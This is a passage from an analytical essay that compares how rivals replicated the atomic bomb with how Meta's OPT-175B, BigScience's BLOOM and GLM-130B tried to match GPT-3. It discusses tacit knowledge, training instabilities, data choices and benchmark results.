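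All the well-documented programmes also treated their first bomb as a step towards a larger arsenal, so they were more ambitious than a single crude weapon required. Two members of the French programme said that the goal was "not simply to make a device explode" but also to take measurements for later designs. MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out that a country with less ambitious aims would find a shorter route to a bomb.

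If only experienced designers could make a bomb work, new programmes should have failed their first tests. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish in 1995, every country's first test had succeeded, and they admitted that this counted against a strong version of their view. North Korea's first test, in 2006, was a later exception, releasing less than a kiloton.

The work was hard even for the teams that succeeded. Plutonium was so expensive that Los Alamos used more than 20,000 explosive castings in eighteen months of trials without plutonium, and later teams had the same reason to be careful. They could make most of their mistakes in cheap trials before risking any plutonium. This took time and a large staff, but they didn't need a teacher who had already built a bomb.

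### From fission to fusion

A country that has an atomic bomb can use it to set off a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from the fusion of light atoms. MacKenzie and Spinardi give dates for five countries that went from atomic to hydrogen bombs.

| Country | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1953 | 4 |
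| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | 8 |
| China | 1964 | 1967 | 3 |

Three of the four countries that followed the United States to the hydrogen bomb got there faster. MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that tacit knowledge may matter less for a hydrogen bomb than for a first atomic bomb, and the designers they interviewed were also more confident that explicit knowledge was adequate for the fusion part. The demonstration effect is another possible explanation. Doubts about early hydrogen bomb designs had slowed the Americans, but after 1952 other countries knew that such a weapon was possible.

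That explanation fits China and Britain better than the Soviet Union, which tested only a year after the Americans and must have done most of its work before it knew they had succeeded. The Soviet device of 1953 was also a simpler kind of weapon. The interval is six years if it runs to the first Soviet test of the modern two-stage design, in 1955. France knew throughout its eight years that a hydrogen bomb was possible, and it was still slower than the United States. Every country also had an experienced team by this stage, so its speed may reflect tacit knowledge it had already acquired.

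### Skills that others can buy or borrow

MacKenzie and Spinardi grant that early history may be a poor guide to later attempts because of black-boxing. At wartime Los Alamos, a "computer" was at first a woman with a mechanical calculator. A group of these women worked for weeks on a single model of an explosion, each doing one operation, such as adding or cubing. Within a few decades, anyone could buy a machine that did all of these operations.

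Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. When researchers first used it, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Later, laboratories bought a machine and trained people to use it. Similarly, a laboratory that wanted a particle accelerator in the 1930s often had to bring in a student of Ernest Lawrence, who had invented the cyclotron at Berkeley. Companies now buy accelerators for industrial work.

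These examples weaken any forecast that assumes the next rival will take as long as the Soviet Union or Britain did. In the earlier calculation, black-boxing raises *q*, a rival's own chance of success, so a demonstration can persuade weaker rivals to try. Iraq's failure shows that black-boxing doesn't raise *q* to 1.

A rival can also get useful skills from people who have never worked on a bomb. Workers at nuclear power stations learn to handle and machine nuclear materials, and specialists in mining and conventional weapons learn to work with explosives. Khariton had studied conventional explosives during the war. Carrigan finds that successful programmes almost always relied on their own citizens and hardly ever recruited foreigners for significant work. But he also finds that they often sent their first generation abroad to train. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne,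 an American nuclear laboratory, and most of what South Africans learned abroad concerned peaceful technology. Personal contact still mattered to these countries, but they could get it without hiring a weapons designer.

The sociologist Benjamin Sims made a related criticism of MacKenzie and Spinardi in 2007. He argued that weapons know-how is spread over many specialties, and that it changes over time rather than vanishing. If he is right, the skill would not all be lost when fifty designers died, because metallurgists and programmers would still have much of it in a form suited to their current work. Adapting it to make a bomb could take years, but they would start ahead of where Los Alamos did in 1943.

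### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country to get the bomb. It tested whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified sources.

According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, team members David Dobson and David Pipkorn had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. The laboratory had expected the work to take one year, but it took three and required about three person-years of effort.

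The managers kept the team apart from the rest of the laboratory and communicated with it only in writing, so that nobody could give anything away through their reactions. When the physicists wanted to run a test, they described it on paper. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), anonymous bomb designers then calculated the result and sent it back. A real Nth country would have had to do the experiment or trust its own calculations, so the team did have some help from experienced people.

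Dobson and Selden completed their design in December 1966. After their last briefing at Livermore, a senior weapons designer named James Frank told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

Wellerstein (2012) questions this in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, pointing out that the evidence that the bomb would have exploded is Dobson's recollection decades later. The censored report includes a critique by two Livermore reviewers. Their calculations disagreed with the team's figures, and they thought the team's confidence in the size of the explosion was unwarranted. Wellerstein suspects that the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most, though he calls this a hunch.

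The records the National Security Archive published in 2025 count somewhat against him. Frank told officials at the time that the experiment had been a success, and a State Department notice called the design workable. But the notice was only an invitation to a briefing, and the government still withholds the calculations, so outsiders can't settle whether the design would have worked.

The physicists themselves thought the demonstration had helped. They wrote that Los Alamos had more people and more experience, but that they themselves had known a bomb could be built. Dobson later called this their big advantage. They also had twenty years of publications on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. No comparison group could have read all that in 1964 without having heard of Hiroshima, so nobody can say how much each advantage helped.

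Even if the design was good, it was a long way from a weapon. The experiment assumed that the country had explosives plants, workshops and a supply of plutonium. One appendix put the cost of the plutonium facilities at about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run them with several hundred staff. Wellerstein adds that the team never had to make nuclear material, cast explosives or assemble anything, and the British and Soviet programmes had much of their trouble with practical work of this kind. Frank also placed the three designers in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and doubted that just any three could have produced the design.

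The experiment suggests that Oppenheimer's 1942 guess that the theoretical work would take about six physicists was reasonable, provided they had computers and a large literature and knew that a solution existed. Los Alamos needed most of its other staff for work that the experiment left out.

### Scoring the forecasts

If the demonstration gave a rival most of what it needed, people who believed this in 1945 should have predicted the Soviet bomb better than people who stressed the difficulty of the engineering. Gordin has collected many of their forecasts. Time's *World War III Preview*, a 1946 review of a book by atomic scientists and others, reports another by the chemist Irving Langmuir. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

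| Forecaster | Date | Years allowed | Year implied | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | about 10 | 1955 | 6 years too late |
| Groves | October 1945 | 5 to 20 | 1950 to 1965 | 1 to 16 years too late |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 6 | 1951 | 2 years too late |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20, in complete secrecy | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | 2 | 1947 | 2 years too early |
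| Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe, physicists | 1946 | 5 | 1951 | 2 years too late |
| Langmuir | 1946 | 3 | 1949 | None |

The physicists clearly predicted the Soviet bomb better than Groves did. Seitz and Bethe thought that almost any industrial nation could start producing bombs in about five years, because there was no essential secret to steal. Langmuir had visited the Soviet Union in the summer of 1945 and thought highly of its scientists. Groves had a low opinion of them, and he doubted that an economy ruined by war could build a nuclear industry.

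Gordin argues that the physicists' forecasts were closer than Groves's for partly the wrong reasons. The obstacles Groves named, such as poor industry and too little uranium, slowed the Soviet project most. But he had not allowed for Stalin, who could force the whole economy to serve the bomb while civilians went without. He also expected his hold on uranium to last, but prospectors soon found that the metal was fairly plentiful. None of the forecasters explicitly allowed for espionage. Seitz and Bethe's five-year estimate was for a country without stolen secrets. The Soviet Union had a description of the American bomb, so its 1949 test doesn't confirm their reasoning.

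Seitz and Bethe's estimate does better as a forecast of how long an industrial country needs once it has decided to build a bomb. Britain and France each took five years from the start of their programmes. But they also discussed Sweden, Switzerland and Argentina, which never built one. All these countries learned in 1945 that a bomb was possible, and their responses depended on whether they wanted one and could pay for it.

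### What carries over to AI

A demonstration's effect on decisions should carry over well from the bomb to AI, since a company's board, like a government, may refuse to pay for a project until someone else has shown that it can work. The difficulty of telling whether a delay came from a lack of skill or a lack of materials carries over too, because an AI developer may spend most of a delay waiting for chips, as the Soviet Union waited for uranium.

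The bomb is a worse guide to how easily AI can be copied. Every country had to make or obtain its own plutonium or enriched uranium, but once somebody has made training software reliable, others can copy it in minutes at almost no cost. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the finished product. Black-boxing should therefore go faster in AI than it did in nuclear engineering, and AI agents that can do some of the work may speed it up further.

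Like the nuclear plants, compute cannot be copied freely. But a developer can rent chips by the hour and still use them after a failed run, whereas a failed nuclear test destroys the material. A rival with enough money may therefore get through this part of the delay sooner than a nuclear programme could.

The same delay also hurts an AI developer more than it hurts a bomb program. A copy of the Nagasaki bomb was still a formidable weapon when the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. A developer that takes four years to match a language model will be far behind the frontier by the time it succeeds.

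## OPT-175B: Meta's attempt to reproduce GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. It later sold access to the model but kept the parameters to itself. On 3 May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a model of the same size. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) say in *OPT* that their primary goal was to replicate GPT-3.

Meta started with much more than the news that GPT-3 worked. OpenAI's paper gave the model's dimensions and main training settings. The chip company NVIDIA had published Megatron-LM, software for splitting a large model across many chips, with an example script for a model of GPT-3's size. Meta's researchers had already trained dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, with up to 13 billion parameters. They had also trained sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, with up to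 1.1 trillion. The new team had 1,024 chips for three months, but it lacked OpenAI's code, training text and staff. The OPT and GPT-3 papers had no authors in common, although Susan Zhang, who did the initial planning for OPT, had once worked at OpenAI on a system that played the video game Dota 2.

Like the Soviet bomb designers, the team had a description of a working original. This makes OPT-175B a harder case for the sceptic than that of a rival who knows only that the original worked. The sceptic has to show that a rich and experienced company still ran into trouble, and that a lack of skill caused it.

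### Two months on 992 chips

The team trained the model on 992 of NVIDIA's A100 chips, each doing up to 147 trillion operations a second, or about 47 per cent of the chip's theoretical maximum of 312 trillion for this kind of arithmetic. No large run gets near 100 per cent, because chips spend much of their time moving data and waiting for one another. Meta combined NVIDIA's Megatron-LM code with its own software. According to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), the resulting speed was about 17 per cent higher than NVIDIA's researchers had published for similar hardware.

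But the chips were often idle. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, notes in *OPT-175B* that the run lasted 63 days, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, although Zhang has said it took 56. The run needed 4.3 × 10²³ operations, which 992 chips at full speed would finish in about 34 days. Lockwood calculates that the job was running 52 to 59 per cent of the time.

A survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), gives a larger estimate of the loss. It compares 25 ideal days with 57 actual ones and concludes that failures wasted 56 per cent of the time. The 25 days fit the 6 × *N* × *D* rule, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Lockwood's total is closer to 8 × *N* × *D*, which would make sense if the chips did each prediction step twice to save memory, a common practice. The speed of 147 trillion operations per second per chip presumably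 includes this repeated work, so Lockwood's estimate is probably better.

Broken hardware caused many of the stoppages, since one faulty chip can halt all the others. Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures. Each time, someone paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. The team replaced more than 100 machines in two months, although at the usual eight chips to a machine the run needed only 124 at a time. Replacements far outnumbered manual restarts, so the team estimated that the run had also restarted automatically more than 70 times.

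The team was also short of training text. OpenAI had not released its own, so Meta combined public collections of books, news, web pages and Reddit conversations. These came to about 180 billion tokens. Meta planned to train on 300 billion, as OpenAI had with GPT-3, so it used the average passage about 1.7 times.

### When the loss diverges

The loss is the average penalty on a batch of text. In a healthy run, it falls quickly at first and then slowly. Sometimes it jumps and comes back down within a few steps, which is called a loss spike. If the loss keeps rising or stays high, the run has diverged, and someone has to intervene.

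The team's main fix was to go back to an earlier checkpoint and continue with a lower learning rate, the number that sets how far the parameters move at each step. A lower rate makes training more stable, but if it is too low the model learns slowly. OPT-175B's peak rate was 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, twice the rate OpenAI had published for GPT-3, so the team may have caused some of the instability by choosing a higher rate.

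Early in the run, the team also lowered the limit for gradient clipping from 1.0 to 0.3. The gradient is the list of corrections that the software calculates for all the parameters, and clipping shrinks them proportionally when the gradient's overall size exceeds the limit. For a gradient of size 3, the software would divide every correction by three under the old limit and by ten under the new one.

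The team also had to choose which checkpoint to restart from. The model's parameters were 16-bit numbers, and very small corrections round to zero in that format. The software therefore multiplied the loss by a scaling factor before calculating the gradient, then divided the factor out afterwards. It lowered the factor whenever the results became too large for 16 bits. The engineers noticed that when the loss diverged, the factor tended to crash to zero and the signals in the model's last layer to surge. They began to restart from checkpoints where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the signals shrank. They based this rule on watching the run and had no explanation for it.

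The team tried to repair the run by replacing its optimiser, AdamW, which turns gradients into parameter changes, with the simpler stochastic gradient descent, but progress soon stalled and the team switched back. Resetting the scaling factor fixed some divergences but not others. Moving to a newer version of Megatron steadied the signals and made training faster.

More than a year after the run ended, Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*. They called the behaviour "previously unexplained" and attributed it to Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based. Five of them had also co-written the OPT paper. Adam moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate times *m*/√*v*, where *m* is a running average of the parameter's recent gradients and *v* is a running average of their squares. If gradients of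 equal size change sign at random from one batch to the next, they mostly cancel in *m*, and with OPT's settings a typical step is about 0.23 times the learning rate. If they all have the same sign, *m*/√*v* is 1 and the step is more than four times as large. So when successive gradients become correlated, many parameters can take very large steps at once, and the combined move may be almost unrelated to the direction that lowers the loss.

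Small experiments would not have revealed the problem. Molybog and colleagues trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters and saw no explosive divergence. A model with 65 billion parameters was moderately unstable, and one with 546 billion had prominent spikes. They said that confirming their theory would take comparable runs with another optimiser. The OPT team had briefly tried another optimiser, and the attempt had gone badly.

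### Decisions in the logbook

Along with the model, Meta released a 114-page logbook in which the engineers on duty recorded what went wrong and how they responded. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a chapter of an online course, goes through the logbook and describes several decisions that nobody could have learned from the GPT-3 paper.

The team abandoned its first full-scale attempt, run 11, after measurements showed major problems, and began a new series with run 12. A bug in the code that splits calculations across chips had already wasted some earlier tuning runs. After days on a run, a team has to judge whether lowering the learning rate again will save it or whether the whole set-up is wrong. While this team decided, idle machines were costing it $2,500 an hour.

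The team also largely stopped looking for better settings. Values that worked on small models did not always work on large ones, and the team had no time for a broad search at full size. After some experiments of its own, it followed other teams' published settings as closely as it could. The GPT-3 paper had listed OpenAI's settings, but the list did not show which were safe to change.

Before the full run, the team trained smaller models in what it called "kitchen-sink" runs, which exposed serious problems with the data. Zhang and colleagues explain that they left out parts of the Pile, a public collection of text, partly because those parts caused gradient spikes in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They also found that the Pile had a particularly large number of duplicates.

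Other entries record bad luck. One reader in a Hacker News discussion started by nharada quotes an entry in which the cloud provider had "fat fingered and deleted our entire cluster" while trying to supply spare machines.

### How close the copy came

Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-175B on sixteen standard language tasks. With no examples in the prompt, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of them and did worse on three. On the other three, both families of models gave erratic results, probably because the test sets were small. One had only 56 questions, so a single answer changed the score by almost two points.

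OPT lagged behind GPT-3 when the prompt included one or more worked examples. The paper is not quite consistent about this, since a chart caption reports the lag but the text describes the average results as similar.

Meta's team had doubts about its comparison of OPT-175B with GPT-3. It had tried to rebuild OpenAI's test procedure from the GPT-3 paper, but on a reading task called MultiRC it could not reproduce GPT-3's published score even when it tested OpenAI's own model through the paid service. The two teams had probably set up the test differently, so the paper did not give enough detail to reproduce even the test. Independent evaluations that test both models the same way are a better guide to how close Meta came.

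The difference in training text also seems to have mattered. OPT-175B was better than OpenAI's model at recognising hate speech but more likely to produce toxic text, and the team suspected that both came from the large amount of unmoderated social media in its training data. By the time Meta released this rough copy of a two-year-old model, Google had described a larger one, PaLM, which generally did better on the standard tasks.

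### Skill, secrets and broken machines

The hardware failures would have hit a team of GPT-3 veterans too, so the days lost to them are weak evidence about the role of tacit knowledge. Better software could have saved many of those days. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a run on about 16,000 chips in which staff had to make a significant manual intervention only three times, because automation handled the other failures. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), a run on 32,000 chips spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on useful training. Hardware still caused 78 per cent of the interruptions in both runs, but Meta had turned most of the recovery work into explicit knowledge.

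Much of what the team learned was explicit knowledge that other developers had not published. The clipping limit, the rule for choosing a checkpoint and the list of troublesome datasets would fit on one page. nharada called such tricks the "true secret sauce" of training. Zhang and colleagues, however, do not think that other developers left these details out mainly to protect a secret. A team that changes several things during a run usually can't afford to repeat the run to find out which change helped, so it can report little with confidence. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their released code may contain details that they failed to mention in the paper. Collins found that the laser builders, too, often did not know which features of their own machines mattered.

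As far as the public record shows, nobody knew what caused the divergences, so the cause was neither tacit knowledge nor unpublished explicit knowledge. OpenAI may have known remedies that it did not publish, but nobody had published an explanation when Meta's team started in 2021.

The best candidate for tacit knowledge is the judgement about when to wait, when to return to an earlier checkpoint and when to abandon a run. The logbook records these decisions and often the reasons for them, but a reader still has to recognise the same problem in another run. Meta's engineers learned enough of this judgement to finish the run without being taught by anyone who had trained GPT-3. By their own estimate, trial runs, smaller models and downtime roughly doubled the total cost. The final run took two of the twenty-four months between the GPT-3 paper and Meta's release, so lack of skill during training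 cannot explain most of the delay. Tacit knowledge may still have mattered more than this suggests, because some of the team had practised on other models during those two years and OPT-175B was weaker than GPT-3 on some tasks.

### What later teams did with the logbook

Meta AI said it was releasing the logbook so that other researchers could build on its work more easily. The survey of training infrastructure uses OPT's failures as data, and the online course teaches directly from the logbook. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, cites the logbook as a rare example of a complete daily record. Yet the Salamandra team had to resubmit its job by hand after every interruption, though it noted that the scheduling software could easily have done this.

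None of these works reports that the logbook saved anyone a failed run. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, still complained three years later that published reports "only show what worked". Its *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) mentions a subtle bug in the code that splits calculations across chips, the same part of the software that had spoiled some of Meta's early runs.

Other researchers have since written down much of what the OPT team did by intuition, though they drew on many runs besides Meta's. *Spike No More* (2023) gives two conditions for avoiding loss spikes, which developers can meet by starting with small parameters in each layer and scaling up the numbers that represent the tokens. The software in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) skips the update when it detects a spike, retries the same text later, and lowers the learning rate if the spike persists.

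Loss spikes are still a problem. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) examines the still unsettled question of why some models are prone to them, as distinct from what triggers each spike. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an openly documented model with 375 billion parameters, trained about five years after OPT-175B. Its developers found that the size of the gradient gave little warning of a spike, and they still used restarts and rollbacks to handle them.

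## BLOOM, and why both public copies fell short of GPT-3

In July 2022, two months after Meta released OPT-175B, an open research collaboration called BigScience finished training BLOOM, another public model, with 176 billion parameters. Hugging Face and a group of French language researchers started BigScience after the French state gave them computing time worth about $3 million. In *BLOOM*, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report that more than 1,200 people from 38 countries signed up and that hundreds of them contributed directly. When the project began, EleutherAI was the only other non-commercial group outside China developing large language models.

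Like Meta, BigScience had GPT-3's published design and enough compute. But it was a new, loosely organised group of many volunteers and a small paid team at Hugging Face, so one might expect it to have had more trouble than Meta.

### A smooth run on a public supercomputer

The final run went better than Meta's. The team used 384 A100 chips, the same type Meta had used, on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and kept 32 more in reserve. It started training on 11 March and invited the public to follow the run online (BigScience, 2022). Training took about three and a half months and just under 1.1 million chip-hours.

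BLOOM needed about 3.9 × 10²³ operations by the 6 × *N* × *D* rule. Averaged over all the chip-hours, each chip did about 99 trillion useful operations a second. The same calculation for OPT-175B gives 58 to 66 trillion, depending on whether the run lasted 63 days or 56. BigScience therefore got roughly one and a half times as much work out of each chip.

One or two chips failed each week. Spare machines took over automatically, and the software saved a checkpoint every three hours, so a crash erased an hour and a half of training on average. A software bug and a full disk each stopped the run for longer, up to ten hours. The training loss spiked only once and soon recovered. Le Scao and colleagues note that they had to intervene less often than Meta's engineers.

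Some of this was luck. At BigScience's failure rate, Meta's larger cluster would have lost between twenty and fifty chips in two months, but Meta replaced more than 100 whole machines. BigScience seems to have had more reliable hardware as well as better preparation.

### The failed model before BLOOM

While preparing to train BLOOM, the engineers spent several months on a model with 104 billion parameters, but its loss kept diverging. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* calls the attempt a complete failure.

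The BLOOM team mainly blamed float16, the 16-bit number format used on its older chips. Float16 cannot hold a number above about 65,500, so even 300 × 300 is too large. Bfloat16, also a 16-bit format, covers the same range as a 32-bit number but is less precise. Small errors disrupt training much less than overflows do. The A100 chips supported bfloat16, and the team switched to it for BLOOM. Meta had trained OPT-175B in float16, which may explain some of its divergences.

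The software's default spread for the random starting parameters, 0.02, was also far too wide for a model of this size. According to the training guide *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, the 104-billion-parameter model could not get past its first few thousand steps until the team discovered this. The engineers took a formula from a paper on NVIDIA and Microsoft's 530-billion-parameter model and set the spread to √(1/(3 × *h*)), where *h* is the width of the model's layers. BLOOM's layers are 14,336 numbers wide, which gives 0.0048, about a quarter of the default.

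BigScience also had personal help from people who had done this before. Developers at Microsoft spent many weeks on the project, and NVIDIA's team answered questions. Both groups warned against float16 after their experience with the larger model. This looks like Collins's laser laboratories, which succeeded after talking to someone with a working laser. But that warning fits in one sentence, and BigScience had already learned it from its own problems with float16. Some of the other advice may have been harder to write down. Hugging Face calls it "practical experiential advice" and ranks the people who shared their expertise above any piece of software.

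The last two months before the run were the hardest for the engineers. They got the new chips very late, and some faults appeared only when all 48 machines ran together. For example, the software froze until they changed how it launched calculations and split the parameters into smaller groups. A team short of compute, practicing on a few machines, could not have discovered such faults in advance.

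### How far BLOOM was a copy

Meta set out to replicate GPT-3, while BigScience wanted a public multilingual model that performed comparably to other recent systems. BigScience's engineers decided against copying an existing design exactly. They started with a design like GPT-3's and tested changes to it on smaller models.

*What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes these tests. Most used models with 1.3 billion parameters, which the team scored on 27 English language tasks without examples in the prompt. Random guessing would average 33.3 per cent. One change, to how the model represents the order of tokens, clearly helped. Models using the kind of method GPT-3 used averaged 41.7 per cent, while those using ALiBi, a published method that makes a model pay less attention to distant tokens, averaged 43.7 per cent.

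Training in many languages had a larger effect in the other direction. A model trained only on English scored 41.7, while one trained on the same amount of text in thirteen languages scored 38.6, losing more than a third of the advantage over guessing. BLOOM's training text covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and only about 30 per cent of it was English. If the tokens divided in the same proportions, BLOOM was trained on roughly 110 billion English tokens, while GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, most of them English. The penalty may have been smaller for the full-size BLOOM, because the team found that larger models handled many languages better.

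The project's principles also shaped its data. Le Scao and colleagues criticise the usual practice of automatically filtering web text for whatever raises test scores. BigScience asked permission to use particular sources where it could, had people choose many of the sources, and let any three fluent speakers add a language if they took responsibility for it. It made these choices deliberately, and OpenAI's recipe would not have served its principles.

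BLOOM is therefore weak evidence about replicating GPT-3 and better evidence about matching its performance, mainly in English, where one can compare the two models directly. Even in English, a low score could mean that the team lacked skill or that it used its compute for something else.

### What the tests showed

BLOOM fell short of GPT-3 for reasons other than the size of its final training run. The table combines figures from Le Scao and colleagues with token counts collected by Jingfeng Yang, an applied scientist at Amazon. The compute figures come from the 6 × *N* × *D* rule.

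| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 175 billion | 176 billion |
| Tokens in the training collection | 500 billion | 180 billion | 341 billion |
| Tokens the model saw | 300 billion | 300 billion | 366 billion |
| Training compute, FLOP | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Electricity for the final run | 1,287 MWh | 324 MWh | 433 MWh |

Both public models used at least as much compute as GPT-3, but Yang (2023), in *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?*, judged that neither matched it. He counted a model as a failure if it was at least as large as GPT-3 but did not reach the results in OpenAI's original paper. Google's PaLM succeeded by that standard, but it was three times as large as GPT-3, and Google had not released it.

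Part of Yang's evidence is weaker than his title suggests. He cites users' experience and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), in which Stanford researchers ran many models through the same tasks. But Yang points out that by then OpenAI was selling versions of GPT-3 that it had probably trained further to follow instructions. He adds that versions of OPT and BLOOM with similar extra training were still much worse than OpenAI's. That comparison is fairer, but the extra training also differed, so it can't show how much of the gap came from the original models.

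In Meta's own tests, whose procedure was uncertain, OPT-175B performed close to the original GPT-3 without examples in the prompt and somewhat worse than it with them. BLOOM's design study compares models on identical tests, but only smaller models.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Average score, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Curie | 6.7 billion | Secret | 49.3 |
| BigScience test model | 13 billion | OSCAR | 47.1 |
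| OpenAI's Babbage | 1.3 billion | Secret | 45.3 |
| BigScience test model | 1.3 billion | The Pile | 43.5 |
| EleutherAI's GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | The Pile | 42.9 |

OSCAR is a filtered collection of web pages, and the Pile mixes web pages with books, academic papers and code. OpenAI's model beat a BigScience model almost twice its size. The researchers suspected that the training data explained the results of both comparisons, but they could not test this because OpenAI had not released its text. They had also inferred the sizes of OpenAI's models from the models' scores, and they could not be sure that these were the models in the GPT-3 paper.

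The scores suggest that OpenAI knew something useful about training that outsiders did not, but they don't reliably measure how far the full-size BLOOM was behind GPT-3. All three large models are now obsolete, so the gap matters only as evidence about copying.

### Checking Yang's diagnosis

Yang blamed the training data first. OpenAI and Google had each trained a classifier, a small program that learns to tell good text from bad, to filter out poor web pages. He observed that neither Meta nor BigScience had done this. BigScience instead relied on fluent speakers, who set thresholds for each language to remove spam and other text not written by humans for humans. The team deliberately avoided ranking the remaining text by quality.

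The design study gives this part of the diagnosis some support. OSCAR and another collection, C4, both come from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, but were filtered differently. The small model scored 41.7 after training on OSCAR and 42.8 after training on C4. The choice of filter therefore made a difference of about a point, although this estimate is based on only one model for each collection.

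The second cause he suspected was duplicate training data, which can lead a model to memorise passages instead of learning general patterns. This explanation fits OPT, whose team had found many duplicates in the Pile, but not BLOOM, because BigScience removed near-duplicate documents in two passes. Yang also mentions research suggesting that duplicates do less harm than people had thought.

Yang's point about diversity is less convincing. He thought BLOOM's training text contained too many academic datasets and too little of the general web. Common Crawl supplied 38 per cent of it through OSCAR, plus some websites the participants had picked, compared with 60 per cent of GPT-3's. But in the design study, the Pile, which includes academic papers and code, scored 42.8, the same as C4, which contains only web pages. Mixing sources made little difference once the web pages were well filtered.

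He also blamed the repairs that Meta's engineers made during the run. Google handled loss spikes in PaLM more simply, by going back about 100 steps and skipping the next 200 to 500 batches of text. Meta's repairs may well have made OPT-175B somewhat worse, but nobody trained a second OPT-175B without them to check. The instability that prompted the repairs could have hurt the model instead. BLOOM needed no such repairs, so they can't explain why it fell short of GPT-3.

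For BLOOM, Yang pointed to an extra normalisation layer, which rescales the numbers representing each token before the rest of the model uses them. The engineers had added it to steady the failed 104-billion-parameter model. Yang's criticism holds up, because when the team then tested the layer on a small model, it lowered the average score from 43.5 to 42.2. They kept it in BLOOM anyway, although they later suspected that bfloat16 had made it unnecessary.

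Training duration explains little of why OPT-175B and BLOOM fell short of GPT-3. OPT-175B was trained on as many tokens as GPT-3, and BLOOM on more. PaLM was trained on 770 billion, which helps explain why it outperformed all three. The limited size of the dataset may better explain OPT's shortfall, since Meta had to repeat much of the text. But BigScience repeated only 25 billion tokens for BLOOM, which it added during training after DeepMind published new advice on balancing a model's size against its data.

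Yang presented all this as probable reasons and personal opinion. He could hardly have isolated one cause from two successes and two failures that differed in dozens of ways.

### A university model that seemed to do better

GLM-130B appears to be an exception to the failure of public models to match GPT-3. Tsinghua University announced it in August 2022, and Zhipu AI, a Chinese start-up, paid for the compute. The model works in English and Chinese and has 130 billion parameters, a quarter fewer than GPT-3. Its developers reported beating GPT-3 by about one percentage point on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, by about four points on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and by about nine points on BIG-bench-lite, a varied set of tasks.

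The developers had reason to put their best results first, and Yang doubted that the advantage would hold across all the tasks in OpenAI's paper. But *GLM-130B* (2022) covers 112 language tasks, so the evidence is not limited to three tests. The developers also published what they learned from failed attempts. Yang singled out two of their methods for keeping training stable, one of which shrinks the updates to the numbers that represent tokens.

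If GLM-130B did match GPT-3 in English, a university group with a sponsor caught up within 27 months of OpenAI's paper, without OpenAI's training text. That would also show that training a model on a second language need not ruin its performance in the first, though two languages are much easier to accommodate than BLOOM's 46. A sceptic can still say that 27 months is a long time, but the group must have spent some of it finding a sponsor and getting chips.

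### Skill, secrets or a different goal

Some of the suspected causes can be compared because researchers in the design study measured their effects on the same 27 tasks. But those effects come from small models trained on different texts, so they can't simply be added up or applied to BLOOM.

| Suspected cause | Model affected | Kind of obstacle | Effect on small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many languages | BLOOM | Choice of goal | 3.2 points lower |
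| Lack of OpenAI's text and filters | Both | Unpublished explicit knowledge | Up to 1.8 points lower |
| Extra normalisation layer | BLOOM | Judgement, with too little compute to check it | 1.2 points lower |
| Repairs during the run | OPT-175B | Partly tacit knowledge | Not measured |
| Duplicates in the text | OPT-175B | Explicit knowledge | Disputed |

The largest measured penalty came from pursuing a goal that OpenAI did not have, so a rival that only wanted to match GPT-3 in English could have avoided it from the start. The next largest probably came from data that OpenAI kept secret. Sceptics who cite the two public models as proof of tacit knowledge are therefore relying mostly on the part of the gap that remains after these two penalties.

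The decision to add the normalisation layer comes closest to a failure of judgement. The team knew how much the layer hurt a small model's performance, but not whether a model a hundred times larger would diverge without it, and finding out could have used up much of the grant. An experienced engineer might have trusted bfloat16 and left the layer out. A richer team could have started one run with the layer and one without, and kept the better one. In such cases compute and skill can substitute for each other, so it is hard to say which one BigScience lacked.

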